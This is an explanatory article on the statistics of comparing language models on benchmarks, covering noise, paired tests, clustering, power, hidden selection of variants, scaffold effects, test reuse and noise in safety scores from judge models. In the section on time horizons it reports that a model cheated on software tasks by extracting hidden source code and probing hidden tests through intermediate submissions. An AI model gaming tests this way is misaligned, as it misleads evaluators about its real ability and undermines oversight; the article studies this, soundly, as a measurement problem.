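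Pairing helps more when the models disagree less. If two models each scored 80 percent and their successes were independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of questions, and pairing would gain nothing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference between models with similar scores is close to p(1 − p), where p is the score. At 80 percent this implies disagreement on about 16 percent of questions, so the 10 percent in the example fits models that are more alike than usual.

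| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Margin with 500 questions | Margin with 1,000 | Margin with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (unrelated successes) | 5.0 points | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 16% (Wang's rule at a score of 80%) | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 2.0 points | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |

### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

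Wang divides the noise in a comparison into two parts that add up:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part, which Wang calls data noise, arises because one model may do better on some questions and the other model on others, so a different set of questions would give a different gap. The second part, prediction noise, arises because a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If two models each had an 80 percent chance of success on every question, all the noise in the gap between them would be prediction noise.

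Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the noise from the answers, which was usually the larger part in Wang's paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half the standard error due to the answers. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Wang suggests that models find the same questions hard because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

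Suppose that, for the two models that disagree on 16 percent of 1,000 questions, the answers contribute a standard error twice as large as the questions do. The total variance of 0.16 then consists of 0.128 from the answers and 0.032 from the questions. If each model answers every question ten times, the variance from the answers falls to 0.0128, and the margin falls from 2.5 points to 1.3. More repetitions help little, because the noise from the questions keeps the margin above 1.1 points. The developer has to report the average score of the ten runs, because the best run's score would be too high.

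Wang estimates a larger gain on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, a gap has to be about 11 points to reach significance without pairing or averaging. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Whether the answers or the questions contribute more noise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, the answers contributed more at a temperature of 0.8 and the questions contributed more at 0.2, but total noise was about the same at both settings. Wang studied only benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and did not adjust for related questions.

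Some developers run a benchmark several times and use the spread of the scores as their error bar. That spread leaves out the noise from which questions the benchmark happens to include. It would be zero for a model that always gave the same answers, even on a benchmark of ten questions.

Developers also can't solve the problem of noise by lowering the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average score is 67 percent. At a temperature of zero, it gets every question right where that chance exceeds one half, so it scores 75 percent. This removes the noise from the answers, but it changes what the score measures and makes the variance between questions about five times as large.

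### Related questions

All these margins assume that each question supplies independent information. In many benchmarks the questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong.

Miller adapts a method from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. It adds a term to the ordinary formula:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group

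Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions in a group, and s̄ is the average score on the whole benchmark. The product is positive when the model scores above average on both questions or below average on both. If results within a group tend to be similar, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary formula is about right. To compare two models, the same method is applied to the difference between their scores on each question.

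Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. By that measure, the 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error. It made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test, where the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51.

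An invented comparison in Miller's article shows how pairing and clustering can change a conclusion. A model called Galleon beats one called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, but loses by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM. With paired and clustered standard errors, only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from noise, even though it is the smallest of the three. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

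### How many questions it takes to detect a gap

A margin of 2 points doesn't mean that a benchmark will reliably detect a true lead of 2 points. Noise makes the measured lead smaller than the true one about half the time, so about half of such comparisons would miss significance. For 80 percent power at the usual threshold, the required number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

where V is the variance of the paired difference on one question and d is the true gap. If two models disagree on 10 percent of questions, V is about 0.10, and detecting a lead of 2 points takes nearly 2,000 questions. A lead of 1 point takes about 7,800.

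Miller recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a gap of 3 points. The example contains an arithmetic slip, because with the correlation Miller assumes between the two models, V should be 1/12 rather than 1/9. Correcting it lowers the figure to about 730. But the example assumes that the evaluator has removed all noise from the answers by reading the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which isn't possible when a model reasons at length before answering. With one ordinary answer per question, detecting the same gap between these models would take about 3,600 questions.

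In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applies a power calculation to the gaps shown on leaderboards. A gap counts as resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a true gap of that size with 80 percent power. The measured gap must therefore be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or lower and is considerably stricter than the usual 0.05 threshold.

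Kotawala compared every pair of five small models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, on four benchmarks. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 fell short of the target. These were all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points met the target. Kotawala then compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps fell short, all of them smaller than 0.9 points.

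An unresolved gap isn't evidence that two models are equal. On one of the four benchmarks, HellaSwag, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The usual version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, and an exact version gave 0.054. Kotawala calculates that the benchmark had about half the questions needed to resolve a gap of that size. One model may well be better, but a repeat of the comparison could easily fail to show it. To conclude that two models are practically equal, an evaluator needs a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter. A lead of 1 point with a margin of error of 2 points is compatible with anything from a true lead of 3 points to a deficit of 1.

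A large gap can be less secure than a small one. On MMLU-Pro, the second and third models were only 1.73 points apart, but they got nearly the same questions right, so fewer than 800 questions would have been enough to distinguish the gap from noise. The fourth and fifth were 6.61 points apart, and Kotawala found that 432 questions would be enough if the questions were treated as independent. But the lead came mostly from particular subjects. When Kotawala treated each subject as a group of related questions, the requirement rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. This adjustment raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six.

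The adjustment treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range, so it is right for someone who wants to know whether the fourth model would also lead on other subjects. Someone who cares only about these 14 has no reason to make it and can be confident of the lead.

### Comparing many models at once

Leaderboards also have a multiple comparisons problem, since ten models form 45 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. In 19 percent of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs showed a statistically significant difference. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to about 4 percent.

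Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether all the models are equally good, and comparing pairs only if that test is significant. The first test has to account for which question each score belongs to, for the same reason that pairing helps with two models. In a comparison of six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, doing so lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

The best and worst of the six models were 5.3 points apart. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. One of these three was borderline, since a slightly different but equally defensible statistical model of the same data gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. A leaderboard would rank that pair in the same order whether or not the difference was significant.

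Stronger models on a larger benchmark gave a similar result. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models from 2024 on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that all three would have been significant without the correction. A paired test, which compares models question by question, might well have confirmed some of these gaps, but Chandrahas had only overall scores.

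### Benchmarks with few questions

The formulas become unreliable on small benchmarks. They assume that an average follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees only for large samples. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* argues that the resulting error bars are usually far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks. For example, if a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still get other questions wrong. The Wilson interval, an older method, gives a more sensible range of 84 to 100 percent.

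For a paired comparison, one can calculate the p-value exactly by counting the possible outcomes. Suppose two models take a test of 50 questions, and on 10 of them only one model is right. If those 10 split 8 to 2, the two-sided p-value is about 0.11, so significance requires a 9 to 1 split, which is a gap of 16 points. Based on simulations of tests with fewer than 100 questions, Arawjo warns against another common approach, the bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the existing results. The resulting software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

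Developers sometimes save money by testing models on a few questions selected from a large benchmark. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how often such selections put two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, no selection method did so at least 80 percent of the time for models 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, just over half of the comparisons among a group of similar-sized models were unlikely to keep their order. Comparing models with similar scores often took 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as more elaborate methods. The full benchmark is also noisy, so matching its order doesn't guarantee that the order is right.

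Leading tests of AI agents often contain fewer than 1,000 tasks, and one of them, Terminal-Bench, has fewer than 100. Once several models can solve some of the tasks, comparing their success rates requires as large a sample as any other comparison. The tests' creators may feel that a small sample is enough because a model can't solve such hard tasks by guessing. Wang accepts this for a single striking success, such as the solution of an important open problem. The chance of success beforehand was close to zero, so one case is convincing, as a DNA match can be.

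### These questions or all questions of the kind

A score can describe how well a model does on a particular list of questions, or how well it would do on all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as report AI 800-3.

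The margin is smaller if only the listed questions matter, because the choice of questions then adds no noise and all the uncertainty comes from the models' answers. In the earlier example, with ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, the margin on the gap between the two models falls from 1.3 points to 0.7. A lead of 1 point would therefore be significant for these 1,000 questions but not for questions of this kind in general. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in the first sense but not in the second.

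Most people read a benchmark score to learn about the wider ability, so they need the larger margin. The narrower question makes sense when the list itself matters, as with a published set of driving-test questions or a group of famous unsolved problems.

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question together with the ability of every AI system, using the same principle as partial pooling. In their tests, it gave similar scores to simple averaging with narrower margins of error, but it makes more assumptions. It also shows whether adding new questions or repeating existing ones would do more to make scores precise. AI systems averaged about 83 percent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logical arguments to check. On the word problems, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions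 than on others, so adding new questions would help more. They were less consistent on each of the logical arguments, where an evaluator would gain more from repeating the existing questions.

"All questions of the kind" remains vague, because people write or collect benchmark questions rather than drawing them at random from a real pool. At most, the margin covers other questions the same people might have produced in the same way. It doesn't show that a lead would carry over to a different exam, let alone to practical work.

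### Faulty questions

None of these margins accounts for mistakes in the benchmark itself, such as a wrong answer key or an automatic check that rejects a correct solution. These mistakes hardly affect a comparison between weak models, but they matter a great deal when scores approach the maximum.

If the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions, two models that correctly answer 97 and 99 percent of all the questions will score about 92 and 94 percent. The gap barely changes, but about 50 of the better model's 60 apparent errors are errors in the key. A third model that saw the key during training and reproduces half of its wrong answers would gain 2.5 points, more than the real difference between the first two. Repeating the questions would give it the same advantage every time, so more data would not help, as with the ancestry bias in the height scores.

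Statistics can help find suspect questions. NIST suggests looking at each question's estimated difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. Another method looks for questions on which better models do worse. Wang warns that when answers vary a lot between attempts, the noise can't be reliably traced to a few questions. Repeating each question helps, because if several strong models keep giving the same "wrong" answer, the answer key is worth checking.

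An expert still has to check the question, and how they choose which questions to check can introduce a new bias. If they check only the questions that models fail, they will find answer keys that reject correct answers but miss those that accept wrong ones. If they know which model would benefit from a correction, they have the same freedom as a researcher who drops items from a questionnaire after seeing the result. Checking a random sample of all questions, without knowing how any model answered them, avoids both problems.

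## How selection and scoring choices create capability gaps

An error bar on a benchmark score is calculated as if nobody picked the score for being high. But whoever reports the score has made a series of choices, often after seeing several results. Each option below is defensible, so these choices are AI evaluation's version of researcher degrees of freedom.

| Choice | Options a developer could defend |
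|---|---|
| Benchmark | Any of several tests of the same skill |
| Version | The original questions or a corrected set |
| Subset | All questions, or only one subject or language |
| Prompt | Different wordings, with or without worked examples |
| Scaffold | Shared software or the developer's own |
| Attempts | One answer, the average of several, or the best of several |
| Compute budget | How long the model may reason and how much it may spend |
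| Failed runs | Count them as failures, repeat them or leave them out |
| Model variant | Any of several finished candidates |

Some of these choices can move a score much further than sampling error does. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving each task in a benchmark scores about 30 percent with one attempt per task. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the model scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Or suppose 360 of 500 runs succeed and 40 crash. The score is 72 percent if crashes count as failures and 78 percent if the developer leaves them out. Either rule is fair if it applies to every model in the comparison.

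### The best of several equal variants

Choosing which variant to publish creates a gap even if all the variants are equally good. If ten of them each have a score with a standard error of 1 point, and their errors are independent, the highest score will average 1.5 points above its true level. In general,

average excess of the best score = c × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors and c depends on their number. It is about 0.6 for two variants, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Variants that answer the same questions share some of their luck, which reduces the excess. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten is about 1.1 points too high.

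Real variants also differ in quality, so selection finds better models as well as luckier ones. If the true levels of ten variants have a standard deviation of 1 point, equal to the standard error, the best score will average 2.2 points above the family's mean. Half of that lead is a real advantage, and the other half is luck that would disappear on a fresh test.

Taking the top score from a public leaderboard involves the same kind of selection, but among models from many developers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this selection inflates the leading score. They drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked all the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the average excess to the size of the full benchmark.

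On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2 percent. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high, and that 13 entries were too close to separate from the leaders. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison is rough because each beaten record was probably inflated too. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks and 81 models.

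When the winner was chosen on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in its score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't account for variants that developers tested but never published.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names, with no obligation to publish the scores. The researchers identified 27 such variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site,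 as they disclosed.

Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's variants, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, but the researchers reported the extreme ends of the scores for that pair, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was real.

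Their simulation of the advantage is less convincing. They give the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. If the variants' ratings are normally distributed, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the simulated spread was arbitrary. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It adds that the two ratings of the identical model have overlapping margins of error. It also denies that large companies received special treatment, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

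The two sides disagree less about the statistics than it seems. The margins of error on the identical models' ratings were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each. The 17-point gap is about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, so LMArena is right that it was ordinary noise. But a developer who can discard the lower rating benefits from that noise. With a standard error of 11, the highest rating among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the standard error falls to about 6, and the highest of 50 ratings would be about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's own figure.

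New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, but only gradually if the site adds them to the old ones. An excess of 11 points based on 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 after 27,000. If the site counts only the new votes, the excess disappears at once.

In its first public reply, LMArena said that it prevents developers from reporting their highest test score by publishing only the score of the model they release. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this reply because developers can still use the scores to choose which model to release. LMArena later answered that helping developers find their best model is good, which is fair to the extent that the variants really differ.

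The site's rules now correct for most of the luck in a model's rating. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, every developer may test several variants, and a model's rating stays "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after release. But the site still shares results for unreleased variants only with their developer, so readers don't learn how many variants each developer tested.

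### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Without the number of hidden variants, nobody can apply a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being significant. They suppose that all k variants are exactly as good as a rival model. The probability that the best of them still beats the rival by more than m is

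probability = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k]

Here G is the luck that all the variants share in the comparison with the rival, ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and every score is in units of its standard error. For a given G, the rest of each variant's luck is independent of the others', so the chance that all k of them stay below m is the chance that a single variant does, raised to the power k.

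For a single variant, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a lead of 1.6 standard errors. For the best of 27 independent tries, it would require 2.9. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them are equivalent to fewer independent tries. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen considered, they were equivalent to between 5 and 19, which would require a lead of between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors. Yang and Chen took the figure of 27 from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena and use it only as an example.

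Yang and Chen applied this to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the top model led by 2.6 standard errors. If its developer had tested 27 variants, the lead would remain significant only if every pair correlated at 0.69 or more. Allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates raises that threshold to 0.85. In the families of public models they measured on the same score, the least similar pair in each family correlated at 0.79 or less, but a private family could be more alike. A lead of 3.0 standard errors on the leaderboard's second version remained significant under every correction they reported for 27 variants, provided all pairs correlated at 0.56 or more.

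The correlation between model variants' results is hard to pin down, even with full data. Yang and Chen tested five variants of a small Qwen model on MMLU and on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark with less than a tenth as many questions. Across all questions, the variants' results correlated at 0.90, but the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. The leaderboard weights the two benchmarks equally, so GSM8K produced 91 percent of the noise in the average, and the variants agreed less on mathematics. The correlation between average scores rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated each MMLU subject as a group of related questions.

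Hidden selection mattered for very few of the published leads, because 391 of the 394 leads between adjacent models on the first version of the leaderboard were not significant even before allowing for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

### Choosing a prompt on the questions that set the score

A developer can also select among prompts for a single model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for 11 small open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They compared several ways of reporting the result. The simplest was to score every shortlisted prompt on all the evaluation questions and report the highest score. Their own method repeatedly splits the questions in two, uses one half to weight the prompts, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half.

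On average, the highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. It matched the reference on whether a tuned prompt beat the default in 109 of 176 cases, while the paper's own method matched it in 167.

However, the reference value favours their method because it uses the same weights. Under those weights, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another counts only about 11 percent more, so the reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist, whereas a developer would normally use the best prompt. For the model Yi-1.5, the default prompt scored 19.6 percent, the best tuned prompt 21.4 and the reference 19.3, so the apparent gain counted as a mistake. But when Zhang and colleagues chose the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, it averaged 21.1 percent over ten splits, so most of the gain seems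 to be real.

The same comparison gives a better estimate of how much luck inflates scores. When prompts were chosen on one half of the questions and tested on the other, scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on average than when prompts were chosen and tested on the same questions. Even this gap slightly overstates the effect of luck, because half the questions are a poorer guide to which prompt is best. Still, an inflation of somewhat under 1 point is as large as many of the leads that developers report.

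### Three time horizons for one model

Scoring rules can make a far larger difference than selection. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests.

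| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a strong model.

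METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. Because the rule predates the result, nobody can have chosen it to make Sol look better or worse. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate under this rule puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the estimate under the most generous rule is more than 20 times as large.

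METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, basing this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Two scaffolds for one model

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the Standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

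OpenAI used the 99.9 percent in its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that people widely compared it with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, as TNW's own launch coverage did. But Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, and the 99.9 percent came from a different one. The change of scaffold accounts for 37 points of the 92-point gap, and the other 55 remain when both models use the Standard scaffold. Astra is clearly better at this benchmark, but the headline comparison exaggerated its lead by two thirds.

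The scaffold mattered more than whether the model reasoned at length. Using the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent, according to TNW. OpenAI had already shown that the benchmark was sensitive to such settings. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a tripling of Sol's score to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

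A model needs some software around it to play at all, so neither scaffold gives the only correct score. The Standard scaffold is better for comparing models from different developers, while the Provider Adapter may better show what a customer using OpenAI's tools would get. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore uses both and explains the difference.

The scaffold makes a smaller difference on older benchmarks, but that difference is still as large as the gaps developers advertise. In Xu and colleagues' ranking for SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 79.2 percent with each of two scaffolds and 76.8 percent with a third, although the model's reasoning settings may also have differed.

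### Whether years of test reuse spoil the rankings

Developers repeatedly see their scores on popular benchmarks and keep the changes that raise them. In theory this should gradually fit their models to the particular questions, but the older evidence is fairly reassuring. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two object-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the resulting fall in accuracy as 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet. Differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

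Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from more than 100 public competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, describe the study as finding little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the previous best, so the test set influences few of their decisions. Another is that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so testing many of them is equivalent to testing far fewer independent models.

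Fregonara and colleagues then tested deliberate misuse of the test set. They trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks, trying 30 combinations of training settings in each run and choosing the best on either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but for 20 of the 24 pairs of model type and benchmark in their main analysis, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the two methods picked the same settings almost half the time. The ranking of models barely changed if everyone tuned on the test set, but a developer who did so alone gained an unfair advantage.

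Even when a ranking is largely preserved, models with nearly equal scores can swap places, so small gaps between them may not be reliable. The language models in this experiment were also tiny by current standards, with at most 142 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). And choosing among 30 settings gives a developer far less room to fit the test than training on its questions does.

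*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports an experiment on training with data similar to the test. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

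If a developer trains a model on the test answers, the ranking becomes meaningless. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small T5 models trained on the test answers for HELM Lite, a public suite of language benchmarks. They scored 94 and 95 percent on MMLU, where the best model on the leaderboard scored 81.

The older evidence also came mostly from tests with a single overall score. Language model test suites usually report many scores, and Allouah and Duchi prove that this can make reusing a test much riskier. With one ranking, the number of questions needed to keep the best score trustworthy grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles it. If there are enough criteria and users can weight them as they like, the number needed in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of submissions,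 so the same increase requires ten times as many questions.

They demonstrated the danger on four language model suites with five to ten tasks each. An automated attacker submitted thousands of programs that each sent questions to one of two existing models at random, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine them into a final entry. When the attacker saw only overall scores, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in about half of the trials. This rose to 95 percent when the attacker also saw the task-by-task results of each program, provided no earlier program had done at least as well on every task.

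The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions and were designed only to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. A leaderboard can limit official submissions, but if the questions and answers are public, a developer can run the benchmark privately as often as it likes.

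## Whether small safety differences between AI models mean anything

Safety scores are subject to the same noise and selection as capability scores, but small differences between them are harder to interpret. Leading models fail few of the prompts in many safety tests, so even a long test yields few failures to compare. Scoring is also less certain, because a program can check most mathematics answers against a key, but deciding whether a reply to a dangerous request was safe takes judgment. Evaluators usually leave this to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers.

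### Counting rare failures

A perfect score doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in four languages, each model answers 670 prompts in English. If a model fails such prompts at a rate p, and the prompts are independent, it passes all 670 with probability

(1 − p)^670

A model that fails on about 0.45 percent of prompts has a 5 percent chance of getting through 670 prompts without a failure. A perfect score on 670 prompts is therefore compatible with any true failure rate from zero up to about that level. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit. Of two models with perfect scores, one might fail once in 250 similar prompts and the other once in a million.

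Comparing two low rates takes many more prompts. For 80 percent power at the usual significance threshold, the number that each model has to answer is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates.

| True failure rates | Prompts per model | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 | 110 and 155 |
| 0.5% and 0.7% | 23,400 | 117 and 164 |
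| 0.05% and 0.07% | 235,000 | 118 and 165 |

The number of failures needed is about the same in all three rows, because the precision of the comparison depends on that number rather than on the number of prompts. With only 1,000 prompts each, the models in the middle row would fail about 5 and 7 times, and the difference would be statistically significant less than one time in ten.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If every prompt that makes the safer model fail also makes the other fail, about 4,000 prompts are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.7 percent. Evaluators can also write harder prompts, which produce more failures. But the score then measures how models respond to determined attackers, and a model that is safer under attack may not be safer in ordinary use.

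### What a judge model adds to the error

Even a good judge model can obscure a difference between two low failure rates. Suppose it catches 90 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. True failure rates of 0.5 and 0.7 percent would then be measured as about 1.4 and 1.6 percent, and roughly two thirds of the flagged replies would be safe. Detecting the difference would take about 75,000 prompts per model instead of 23,400.

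The judge can also create a difference. If it wrongly flags 1.2 percent of one model's safe replies and 1 percent of another's, perhaps because the first model writes longer refusals, two equally safe models will appear to differ by about 0.2 percentage points. Testing more prompts would only make this false gap more statistically significant.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much of the error in a safety score comes from the judges. The analysis used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and the replies of four models. Three judge models scored the 141 usable replies several times, following differently worded instructions. Apart from some smaller terms, the variance of the average score is

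variance = A/N + B/M + C/(N × M) + D/(V × M)

where N is the number of replies scored, M the number of judges and V the number of wordings. A is the variance between replies, and B is the variance between judges in how strict they are overall. C measures how much judges disagree about particular replies, and D how differently they respond to a change of wording.

| Source of error | Share of the variance | What reduces it |
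|---|---|---|
| Judges' overall strictness (B) | 43.8% | More judges |
| Differences between replies (A) | 20.8% | More questions |
| Disagreement about particular replies (C) | 16.7% | More questions or judges |
| Judges' response to wording (D) | 12.4% | More wordings or judges |
| Everything else | About 6% | Varies |

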